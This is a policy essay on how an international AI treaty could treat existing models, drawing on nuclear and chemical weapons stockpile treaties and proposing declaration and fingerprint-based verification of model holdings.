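An agreement can allow existing models. Users then lose nothing, and the agreement needs no inspectors and avoids an unenforceable ban on published weights. But it also preserves the lead of whoever is ahead when training stops. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China might not accept an agreement that made this gap permanent, and if it did accept, it would have a strong reason to steal the better models.

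Allowing old models also encourages companies to train more of them before the cut-off date. MIRI's draft sets that date at the agreement's entry into force, so a company could spend the months between signature and entry into force training the largest model it can afford. Finke points out a similar problem when a limit is about to end, since developers who expect it to expire can spend its last months preparing for the next race. An earlier cut-off, such as the day governments announce negotiations, would remove much of the incentive to rush before the agreement takes effect. Governments would then need evidence of when each training run took place, which cloud records could often supply.

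A freeze lets holders keep and run a model but not change it. MIRI's draft comes close to this for the largest models. A freeze complements a training limit because it stops people from using an old model as the starting point for a better one. But it also stops developers from fixing faults, such as a newly discovered way to make a model help with weapons. A workable freeze would therefore need an exception for small safety repairs, which inspectors would find hard to tell from small improvements. A freeze on copying is harder still, because a company makes new copies whenever it adds servers. The rule would have to allow copying only within approved sites.

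Under a licence, named holders may keep a model if they store it in approved places, protect it well and let auditors in. Everyone else has to delete it. The public keeps the services it uses, thieves have fewer places to steal the model from, and finding a copy outside the licensed sites is enough to prove a violation. The EU's transition rules are a mild version of this approach. They let companies keep selling old models if they meet certain conditions by a deadline.

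The main objection to licences is political. Most of the holders would be American or Chinese, and other states would be promising never to have models that the United States and China keep. Offering them guaranteed access to the licensed models might make this more acceptable, but the June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 will make such guarantees harder to believe. Licences also don't work for published models, which already have too many holders to name.

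Withdrawal goes further by taking a model out of service while keeping the weights in secure storage. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 showed that a company can do this quickly and undo it within weeks. The main advantage of withdrawal is that states can bring the stored models back if they later relax the limit in steps, as Finke envisages. But users lose the service in the meantime, and if the treaty collapses, each state can restart its stored models almost at once. Splitting the decryption keys between rival states would reduce that risk if no one had kept another copy.

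Destroying models deals with that danger most directly, because nobody can steal or revive a model that no longer exists. It would also remove the leading state's advantage. But it can't be undone, and researchers would lose models they need to study how AI systems fail. Governments might also have to compensate the owners. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could owe compensation under the Fifth Amendment if it seized chips, and companies would surely make the same claim for weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

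Destroying a model also delays a company less than it seems to, because the company still has its data, code and engineers and could train the model again if the agreement failed. A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes only about two weeks on a hundred thousand H100s, so deleting the weights only briefly delays a state that keeps that many chips. Destroying models therefore makes most sense together with strict control of chips, or as the penalty for an illegal run.

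An agreement can treat different models differently. It could license the most capable closed models, withdraw any that are too dangerous to run, and order the destruction of weights from illegal training runs. Models published before the cut-off date could go on a list of tolerated models, with a cap on further training. The cap should apply to the total post-training of a model, unlike MIRI's cap, so that holders can't split a large modification into several smaller ones.

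## The nuclear dispute over production bans and existing stocks

States have argued over much the same choice for nuclear weapons since the 1990s. The proposed Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty would ban them from producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. These are the main fissile materials, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. States have never agreed on whether the treaty should also cover the material they already have, which is partly why it still doesn't exist.

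### The mandate that left stocks open

In 1993 the UN General Assembly called by consensus for a ban on producing fissile material for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament, where any member can block a decision, asked the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon to find negotiating terms that all members could accept. Pakistan, Algeria, Iran and Egypt held out for terms that mentioned existing stocks, according to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995). India and the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) replied that the 1993 resolution mentioned only future production. Earlier resolutions that included stocks had won large majorities but never consensus.

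*Report of Ambassador Gerald E. Shannon of Canada on Consultations* (Shannon, 1995) proposed a mandate that refers only to production, but recorded an understanding that the mandate "does not preclude any delegation" from raising past production. Both sides accepted this because each could interpret it in its own way. The Conference agreed to open negotiations in 1998 and again in 2009, but the first round lasted a few weeks and Pakistan prevented the second from starting. An AI agreement that promised to "limit frontier models" without mentioning existing ones might get signatures in the same way and lead to the same dispute later.

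### Who holds what, and what they want

The world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025, according to *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium are in weapons or available for them. The table gives each state's share of that material. Its figures come from *World nuclear forces*, a yearly survey by the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI that draws on IPFM's work.

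| State | Uranium for weapons (tonnes) | Plutonium for weapons (tonnes) | Still producing for weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 672 ± 120 | 88 ± 8 | No |
| United States | 361 | 38.4 | No |
| France | 25 ± 6 | 6 ± 1 | No |
| United Kingdom | 22 | 3.2 | No |
| China | 14 ± 3 | 2.9 ± 0.6 | No |
| Pakistan | 5.5 ± 1.6 | 0.62 ± 0.21 | Yes |
| India | None listed | 0.73 ± 0.17 | Yes |
| Israel | 0.3 | 0.87 ± 0.1 | Probably |
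| North Korea | Uncertain | 0.04 | Probably |

Russia and the United States have at least nine-tenths of each material. Neither needs to make more, so they would give up almost nothing under a production ban. Pakistan made this complaint at the UN in 2025, calling the treaty a "cost-free endeavour" for its main supporters and a "non-starter" if it did not cover existing stocks. An earlier Pakistani envoy said the treaty would permanently freeze a strategic disadvantage for his country, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

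Pakistan's main worry is that a production ban would lock in an Indian lead, which the table doesn't clearly show. India has only slightly more weapons plutonium, a difference well within the margin of error, and Pakistan also has several tonnes of weapons uranium. But SIPRI estimates that India has about 11 more tonnes of plutonium from power reactors, which India intends to use as fuel and has not put under international inspection. SIPRI considers such plutonium usable in weapons. At 8 kilograms per weapon, a standard planning figure, 11 tonnes would be enough for nearly 1,400 weapons. Whether a ban would keep Pakistan behind India therefore depends on whether this plutonium is counted as weapons material.

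A less flattering explanation of Pakistan's position is that it is still producing fissile material, so every year without a treaty lets its stock grow. Both explanations could be true.

India wants a ban on future production only. In *Statement by Mr. Ranjan Mathai, Foreign Secretary*, Mathai said that the treaty would be a step towards disarmament but not a disarmament measure itself. In its *Statement at CD SB 2 on 18th March 2025* (2025), India also objects to any undue burden on permitted military activities, a position that would suit a country enriching uranium for naval reactors. India rejects a voluntary moratorium as a substitute, arguing in its *Statement at CD SB 2 on 11 February 2025* (2025) that states could reverse one and nobody could verify it.

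The recognised nuclear-weapon states mostly side with India on stocks. Draft treaties from the United States in 2006 and France in 2015 both dealt with future production. The five states disagree about moratoriums. According to the Pakistani think tank CISS (2026), the United States complains that China is the only one of them without a moratorium. SIPRI believes that China stopped producing fissile material for weapons by 1991, but China has made no promise not to resume.

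A production ban also would not stop a state from building weapons with fissile material it already has. According to IPFM, France has said it will use material from the weapons it retired in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary. Similarly, a company could obey a training cap and keep building new products from a model it has already trained.

### Compromises between the two positions

Two UN expert groups, each with members from 25 states, looked for compromises between banning only future production and also covering existing stocks. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to make recommendations on possible aspects* (2015) lays out a range of designs, and the second group added detail in 2018. Most of these designs have a fairly natural counterpart for AI.

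| Design for fissile material | Counterpart for AI models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban future production only | Cap training and leave existing models alone | Leaders keep their lead |
| Also ban adding to weapons stocks by purchase, transfer or diversion | Also ban acquiring others' models or moving civilian models into military use | Hard to check without knowing the starting stock |
| Let states volunteer surplus material, which can never return to weapons | Let states volunteer models for permanent retirement | States may volunteer nothing |
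| Declare existing stocks, except material made for weapons | Declare commercial models but not military ones | Exempts what rivals fear most |
| Agree a framework now and protocols on stocks later | Agree a training cap now and a possession protocol later | Holders may never agree to the protocol |

Voluntary disposal of existing stocks has a poor record. In 2000 Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of surplus weapons plutonium. Russia suspended its part in 2016. The United States ended its disposal programme in May 2025, and Russia formally left the agreement that October. Promises to retire AI models would be even easier to reverse, because a single hidden copy is enough to restore a model.

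The framework design looks the most useful for AI, since governments could cap training before settling who may keep which models. Meyer (2018), in *UN high-level fissile material cut-off treaty expert preparatory group report*, quotes the second group's suggestion that the later protocols could follow "a specific timeframe". A timetable helps only if missing it has consequences. Once training is capped, the leading states have little reason to negotiate away their models. The other members could insist that the cap lapse if there is no protocol after, say, three years, but that would threaten to restart the race the treaty was meant to stop.

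The second group's chair, Heidi Hulan, said in Arms Control Today's *Fissile Material Report Points Toward Treaty* that there was little left to do except negotiate. Meyer thought the group had only produced another list of options without narrowing them. Pakistan had refused to take part, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Eight years later there are still no negotiations, so Meyer's pessimism looks right. The states lacked a political bargain, and more technical work on treaty designs could not produce one.

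### A training cap would freeze unequal holdings too

Suppose state A's best model took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, state B's took 10²⁵, and state C has nothing above 10²⁴. A treaty then caps all new training at 10²⁴ FLOP. The three states make identical promises, which satisfies the UN experts' test that a non-discriminatory treaty applies its obligations equally. But A still has the strongest model, and C has promised never to build one like it. C could fairly object, as Pakistan does to a ban on producing fissile material, that the treaty locks in existing advantages.

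A has a better answer than the nuclear powers do. The United States stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1988 and highly enriched uranium in 1992, before the cut-off talks began, so a production ban would take away something it no longer wanted. American AI companies are still training larger models and would have to give up their next ones under a training cap, so the leader may well refuse it.

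The state most likely to block a production ban may be one with a modest nuclear arsenal rather than one with none. Most states without nuclear weapons already gave up producing material for them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a ban would change little for them. The resistance comes from a state with a modest arsenal and a rival next door. In AI, that description fits China better than a country with no frontier developers. Finke cites an estimate that the United States leads by seven months. That lead is small compared with the gaps between nuclear arsenals, but a cap could make it last.

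A possession limit at 10²⁴ FLOP would remove this objection because A and B would also have to give up their best models, but that would give them both a reason to stay out of the agreement.

### What covering stocks would force states to reveal

A treaty can't limit stocks without some idea of how large they are, and nuclear states guard that figure because rivals could use it to estimate how many more weapons a state could build. Only the American and British figures for weapons material are based on official data, according to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*. The rest are outside estimates, and some are very rough. The estimate for Russia's uranium could be off by 120 tonnes in either direction, which is nearly twice the combined weapons uranium of all the other states in the table, excluding the United States and North Korea (whose stock is unknown). SIPRI notes a 2014 analysis that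 would cut the French figure from 25 tonnes to between 6 and 10.

Some experts in the 2015 group doubted that states could give accurate totals even if they wanted to, because production went on for decades. An honest mistake might then look like cheating. Others thought that declarations would build trust even if nobody could fully verify them.

AI records are much newer than nuclear ones, and companies already publicize most of their frontier models. But a government would be unlikely to declare stolen models or those that an intelligence agency had trained or adapted in secret. Disclosing a location is also riskier for weights than for plutonium, because a rival could steal weights over a network. A declaration might therefore have to identify AI models without saying publicly where they are.

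A training limit doesn't entirely solve this problem. If nobody recorded which models existed when the treaty began, a state caught with an unfamiliar model could claim that it predated the treaty. Some of the UN experts wanted declarations of past nuclear production for a similar reason, to give inspectors a baseline. A confidential list of existing models would make a training limit easier to enforce, even if everyone could keep every model on it.

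### The test ban and the prohibition treaty

Two other nuclear treaties give some idea of which states join each kind of ban. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions but lets states keep their weapons. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons of 2017 bans possession along with development, testing, production and use.

By 2025, 187 states had signed the test ban and 178 had ratified it. All five recognised nuclear-weapon states signed, but the United States and China never ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Israel has signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea haven't signed. The treaty has never entered into force because it must first be ratified by all 44 states listed as having nuclear reactors or research programmes in the 1990s. Even so, North Korea is the only state known to have carried out a nuclear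 test explosion between 1999 and 2025.

The prohibition treaty entered into force in January 2021, and 65 states had ratified it by June 2022, according to Human Rights Now's *Summarized Report on the First Meeting of States Parties* (2022). By late 2024, 73 states had ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. Although Pakistan insists that a production ban should also cover existing stocks, it took no part in negotiating the prohibition treaty and voted against the UN resolution supporting it in 2025, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. It apparently wants the gap with India closed without giving up its own weapons first.

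States with nuclear weapons were therefore more willing to give up an activity than to give up weapons they already had, though they often did not ratify bans on the activity either. This is only weak evidence about AI, because the prohibition treaty requires complete disarmament, while a possession limit could let licensed holders keep their models. It is better evidence against a flat ban like Miotti's, which would take effect after two ratifications and could easily come into force among states that have no frontier models.

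States may also reject a ban on an activity because they consider it unfair. The United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests before it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. India refused to sign, partly because the treaty set no deadline for disarmament and let advanced states improve their weapons by other means. India tested its own weapons in 1998.

### Where the comparison fails

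Fissile material can't be copied, so evening out nuclear stocks requires some state to give something up. If Russia gave Pakistan a tonne of plutonium, Russia would have a tonne less. State A, however, could give C a copy of its best AI model and keep the original. This makes the inequality easier to remedy in AI, at least in principle, although A would lose its lead and another government would have a dangerous model. Giving C supervised access without the weights would reduce the danger, but A could cut off that access.

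A nuclear agreement can limit stocks to a number of tonnes, but an AI agreement has to specify which models a state may have, because extra copies of a model add so little to the first.

Models also lose relative value as others improve, whereas plutonium stays useful. The main isotope in weapons has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and a bomb remains dangerous even after a rival builds a better one. In the example, C may train with a fiftieth of the compute that A used. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, C's permitted runs will match A's old model after ln(50) ÷ ln(3), or about 3.6 years. If they become six times as efficient each year, C will catch up in about 2.2 years. A can stay ahead somewhat longer by improving its old model within the post-training cap.

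C can catch up only if the training cap stays where it is and research continues, but MIRI's draft would restrict that research. If the treaty stops algorithmic progress, or lowers the cap to keep pace with it, C never catches up and the old models remain the most capable. Pakistan's argument therefore applies more strongly to AI as the training limit becomes more effective.

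## How chemical and nuclear treaties make states declare stockpiles

Usually only the state knows how large its stocks are, so chemical and nuclear treaties first require it to declare them. Inspectors then check the declaration for correctness (whether what it lists is true) and completeness (whether it lists everything). Correctness is much easier to check, because the state has told inspectors where to look.

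### Declaring and destroying chemical weapons

Article III of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives each new member 30 days to declare its chemical weapons, or declare that it has none. Members must also report any chemical weapons they have sent or received since January 1, 1946, and any plant that has made them since then.

The declaration must be detailed enough for inspectors new to the country to find and count the weapons. OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the Convention's verification annex, requires the total quantity of each chemical, the name and coordinates of each storage site, and a diagram showing the bunkers. Each site's inventory includes empty munitions and specialised equipment. A state with 2,000 artillery shells, each holding 3 kilograms of sarin, would declare the type and number of shells, the weight of sarin in each, and a total of 6 tonnes.

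Inspectors then visit the storage sites, count the munitions and compare the results with the inventory. They can put seals on bunkers and containers so that they don't have to repeat the full count on the next visit if the seals are intact. From then on, the state may normally move the weapons only to a destruction plant. Inspectors stay at the plant while it operates and record what goes in.

The Convention required states to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of its entry into force, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten, by April 2007. Under the annex's rules on the *Order of destruction*, a state that could not meet an early target because of exceptional circumstances could propose a different one. Members could extend the final deadline by up to five years, but the United States still missed it by more than a decade.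 Its destruction programme took over 30 years, according to VOA.

The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition at a plant in Kentucky on July 7, 2023. That completed the destruction of members' declared stockpiles, which totaled 72,304.34 tonnes, according to OPCW (2023). Russia and the United States had declared more than nine-tenths of that total. Russia declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*.

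The total leaves out anything that members did not declare and any weapons in the four countries outside the Convention (Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan). In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed everything it had declared. The Novichok attack in Salisbury came less than six months later. Britain blamed Russia, which denies responsibility. If Britain is right, Russia either kept some nerve agent or made more, and inspectors did not detect it despite years of careful weighing at declared sites.

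The Convention deals with undeclared sites through challenge inspections. Any member may request an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, by contrast, a challenge inspection can go ahead only if the treaty's council approves it by consensus.

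In a challenge inspection, the inspected state can take up to 108 hours after inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. It may also remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. But 108 hours is rarely enough to clean every trace of nerve agent from a building. By 2024, no member had requested a challenge inspection, even in Syria. One likely reason is that finding nothing would seem to clear the accused state.

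### The exemption for protective research

Armies and laboratories need small amounts of real nerve agent to test gas masks, detectors and antidotes. The Convention therefore lets each state hold up to one tonne in total of the chemicals on Schedule 1, its strictest list, for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

Most of the production must happen at a single small, government-approved facility. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. One other facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes. Laboratories do not have to declare production of less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine, as long as it is not for protective purposes. States report every year on the larger facilities, which the OPCW inspects. They may transfer the chemicals only to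 other members, who may not pass them on.

This exemption is tolerable because an army would need far more than a tonne of nerve agent to fight a war, and the small vessels keep the facility from quickly making that much. The quantity limit gives much less protection against assassinations or terrorism, for which a few kilograms can be enough.

### Accounting for nuclear material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their nuclear material. A state must send the agency an initial report within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. The report lists the state's plutonium, uranium and thorium by weight, and for enriched uranium it includes the weight of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The state also describes the design of each plant, and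 the state and the agency agree on areas where operators can measure all the material that enters and leaves.

For each area, the operator keeps accounts much like those of a warehouse. About once a year it measures everything on hand and compares the result with the books:

**Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock**

The table shows a year's accounts for an invented plant that extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.

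| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 200 |
| Additions | 900 |
| Removals | 850 |
| Closing stock according to the books | 250 |
| Measured closing stock | 246 |
| Material unaccounted for | 4 |

The missing 4 kilograms could be measurement error or plutonium stuck to the inside of pipes, so they do not prove theft. The IAEA expects the balance at this kind of plant to have an uncertainty (one standard deviation) of about 1 percent of the plutonium passing through, which is about 9 kilograms when 900 kilograms pass through.

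The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as a significant quantity, which is roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make one bomb. If inspectors set their alarm to go off by mistake in only 5 percent of years, the alarm level at the example plant would be about 15 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would then set off the alarm only about 22 percent of the time. To catch such a theft 95 percent of the time, the uncertainty would have to be below about 2.4 kilograms. If the uncertainty is 1 percent of the material handled, the plant could handle no more than about 240 kilograms a year.

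Accounting alone is therefore too weak for large plants, so the IAEA combines it with seals, cameras and more frequent checks. One traditional seal is a metal cap with unique scratches inside. Inspectors photograph the scratches before attaching the seal and compare them with the photograph after removing it. Cameras take pictures often enough to record anyone moving a heavy container. If the seals and pictures show no interference, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement of the container's contents.

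None of this covers a plant that the state has never declared. Iraq had an IAEA safeguards agreement in the 1980s but ran a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional protocol, which binds only the states that accept it. Those states declare more of their nuclear activities, and inspectors may visit more places and collect environmental samples.

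### What the START treaties declared

The IAEA's safeguards do not cover the weapons of the five recognised nuclear states. The United States and Russia gave each other information about their weapons under a series of treaties. START, signed in 1991, made each side list its long-range missiles, launchers and bombers and their locations. It counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, regardless of how many it actually carried.

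New START, signed in 2010, counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles. It allowed each side 1,550 warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The two countries exchanged data twice a year and gave each missile and bomber a unique number, and each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which were covered to hide their design.

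New START did not require either side to declare how many warheads it kept in storage. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) gives expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads for each country, of which about 1,700 are deployed. That leaves about 2,300 on each side that the treaty did not limit. The deployed figure is above the treaty's limit of 1,550 mainly because New START counted each bomber as a single warhead, however many it could carry. The negotiators concentrated on missiles and bombers because satellites can see silos, submarines and airfields. Stored warheads are much smaller, and the two countries have never agreed on a way to count them.

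New START ended on February 5, 2026, but inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia had halted the data exchanges in 2023. According to WHEE's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*, the United States still never accused Russia of exceeding the treaty's limits. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, told the article's reporters that American intelligence could judge Russian compliance on its own.

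The treaty has not been replaced. Six months after it ended, the two countries were not discussing a replacement, according to a source quoted in Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*. Agreeing on that need does not limit any weapons or require anyone to declare them.

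### Syria and Libya: what new governments disclosed

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which other countries helped to remove and destroy. But the OPCW soon took samples from a military research site and found traces of nerve agents that the declaration did not explain. Bashar al-Assad's government had amended the declaration 17 times by mid-2021, but it was still incomplete when rebels overthrew him in December 2024. By then the OPCW was worried about both undeclared weapons and declared ones whose fate it could not verify (OPCW, 2024).

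The strongest early evidence against Syria's declaration was a sarin attack. Syria was supposed to have given up all its sarin by 2014, but its forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) recounts. The attack showed that sarin remained or that someone had made more, but not where the rest was.

Syria's new government let inspectors into sites that Assad's government had kept closed. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that, beyond the 26 locations Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have had a role in the programme. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these and interviewed former weapons experts. Samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents. The government also handed over 37 sealed boxes of documents,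 the last three of which held more than 7,500 pages.

Early that month, inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab 48's *سورية* (2026) reports that Syria's mission to the OPCW counted 54 bombs like those used in a 2017 attack and 25 surface-to-surface munitions like those used in Ghouta. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* reports that Britain told the UN Security Council the find disproved Assad's claim to have had no active chemical programme after 2014. The munitions alone are better evidence that his government hid weapons than that it produced them after 2014, since it may have made them earlier.

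In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration again, adding a production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. OPCW inspectors confirmed in August that the inventories matched the recent declarations and watched 42 bombs being destroyed, according to an automatic transcript of a Security Council meeting (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). It was the first time since 2014 that the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions.

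Syria may have to correct its declaration again. In early November, an OPCW team found more equipment that was probably connected with making or using chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026). Syria's foreign minister blames land mines, damaged sites and missing records for slowing the search, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Even a cooperative government can lose track of large metal objects. Syria's government has had to investigate how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after it had reported them to the OPCW.

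Libya's case was similar but much smaller. Muammar Gaddafi's government joined the Convention in 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, along with chemicals for making more and about 3,500 empty bombs. Inspectors checked these stocks for years without learning of others. After rebels overthrew Gaddafi in 2011, the new authorities told the OPCW about additional mustard agent and munitions. Inspectors visited in January 2012, examined the agent and confirmed that several hundred munitions, mostly artillery shells, were chemical weapons that Libya should have declared. Libya destroyed the last of these munitions in early 2014.

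### North Korea and South Africa: evidence of past production

In its initial report to the IAEA in May 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods, in a single operation in 1990. IAEA inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant where the separation took place and sent the dust to laboratories.

Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separating plutonium from used fuel removes the americium, so inspectors can date the separation by measuring how much has built up since. The americium-241 equals about 5 percent of the remaining plutonium-241 after one year and about 16 percent after three. The North Korean samples pointed to at least three separation operations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste,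 so there had to be more plutonium and more waste somewhere.

American satellite pictures showed two sites where North Korea seemed to have hidden waste. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of them in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The samples proved that its report was false but did not show how much plutonium was missing. US intelligence thought the missing plutonium might be enough for one or two bombs. Inspectors never determined the amount, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

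South Africa shows how a willing government can support a declaration about the past. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and sent the IAEA an initial report that included highly enriched uranium. In March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk revealed that the country had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining. The IAEA had to find out whether South Africa had declared all the uranium its enrichment plant had ever made.

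An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium, known as tails. It does not create or destroy uranium-235, so inspectors can calculate how much should be in the product:

**Uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the tails − losses**

Suppose a plant processed 100 tonnes of natural uranium containing 711 kilograms of uranium-235, or 0.711 percent. If the tails contain 0.46 percent uranium-235 and losses are negligible, about 250 kilograms went into the product. If the tails actually contain 0.45 percent, the product received about 10 kilograms more. An error of 0.01 percentage points in measuring the tails can therefore hide a large part of a bomb's worth of uranium, and such errors add up over a plant's lifetime.

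South Africa gave inspectors the plant's operating records and access to the tails and former staff. The first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy, so the inspectors checked years of daily records and measured more of the stored material. In 1993 the IAEA concluded that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. This does not rule out a small hidden quantity. But the records, the tails and the staff's accounts were hard to falsify consistently, and South Africa had little reason to keep material for bombs it had already given up.

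### The physical features behind these checks

Inspectors can check a declaration by weighing the material. If a state removes 8 kilograms of plutonium, its stockpile falls 8 kilograms short of the declared amount, even if the difference is too small to detect. To replace it, the state has to produce more or buy it from someone else.

Inspectors also need to recognise the material, which can leave traces in a building after a state has removed the weapons. The isotopes in a speck of plutonium dust can reveal when someone separated it. Nerve agents break down into characteristic chemicals that can remain in soil or concrete for years.

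Most production requires specialised plants, so inspectors can start there. They can use a reactor's power and operating history to estimate how much plutonium it could have made, then ask where the plutonium went. Separating plutonium from used fuel also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can sometimes detect from a distance. Uranium enrichment with modern centrifuges is easier to hide, because the buildings are small and use little power. Chemical plants are harder to judge than reactors, because many have ordinary commercial uses.

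Destroying a large stockpile of chemical weapons takes long enough for inspectors to watch. Workers have to open old shells, drain or burn the agent and treat the waste, which leaves the shells unusable. Syria's declared chemicals took about six months to leave the country in 2014, and removing and destroying them required cargo ships, naval escorts and treatment plants abroad.

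## Declaring and checking holdings of AI models

A state could declare the AI models it holds, and inspectors could check much of that declaration with methods that exist or are in development, even though they can't weigh a model or find traces of it in the soil years later. Finding a copy that the state had left out would be much harder.

### What a declaration would contain

Suppose a state holds one covered model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up two terabytes. The table shows a hypothetical declaration for it.

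| Field | Example entry | What inspectors could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | "Model A-17", a trillion weights, 100 billion of them active | The file and its configuration |
| Fingerprint | A 64-character code for each file | The same code, recalculated on site |
| Origin | Trained by a named company, March to May 2027 | Company records and staff |
| Training compute | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Job logs, chip register, electricity bills |
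| Test results | Scores, with the test version, harness and date | A repeat of the test |
| Copies | Four sites, with at most 20,000 H100-equivalents running the model | Site visits, network and power records |
| Authorised hosts | Two cloud companies and one ministry | The hosts' own declarations |
| Derivatives | Two compressed versions and one with extra training | Their fingerprints and weights |
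| Losses | One suspected theft in August, reported within three days | Network records |

A state would declare every site that may hold the weights, including backup stores, and the maximum computing capacity that may run the model there. This makes more sense than declaring an exact count of copies, which would be out of date within the hour because a company loads more copies whenever demand rises. The state would notify the agency before sending weights to a new site, report losses within days, and update the rest of the declaration every quarter.

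The agency could publish a short register listing each model's name and responsible state, but keep the sites and hosts confidential to avoid helping thieves.

Existing proposals mostly ask states to declare chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners and users of large chip clusters report what they own and what they run on it. It focuses on chips partly because stored data takes up so little space. A limit on possession needs a declaration that lists each model and where it is stored, including places with no AI chips, such as backup storage. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) includes a model registry, but only in an appendix of other mechanisms.

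### What a fingerprint proves

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that a computer calculates from every bit of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. The same file always produces the same code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. A computer that processes two gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes to fingerprint the two-terabyte model.

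If inspectors calculate a model file's fingerprint, a code derived from its contents, on site and it matches the declared one, the file is the one that was declared. Fingerprints reveal nothing useful about the weights, so rival states could exchange them years before they were willing to admit inspectors. A fingerprint deposited early could also prove later that an unfamiliar model predated the treaty.

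A model's fingerprint doesn't show how the model was trained, what it can do or how many copies exist. A state could also deposit fingerprints of worthless files to disguise how many models it has. The agency should therefore be able to demand a random sample of the fingerprinted files.

Any change to a model file defeats a search for known fingerprints. Changing the last bit of one weight in a trillion makes no practical difference to the model, but it changes about half the bits of the fingerprint, so the new fingerprint is no more similar to the old one than an unrelated file's would be. A thief could evade the search this way within minutes.

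Honest holders change files too, usually by compressing them. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the files were made for an outsider to rebuild them bit for bit. For four of the collections, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing compiler setting and, in some cases, the exact compression recipe. They could then rebuild seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. A treaty could require holders to record these details whenever they compress a covered model, so that inspectors could rebuild the compressed copy from the declared original and compare fingerprints.

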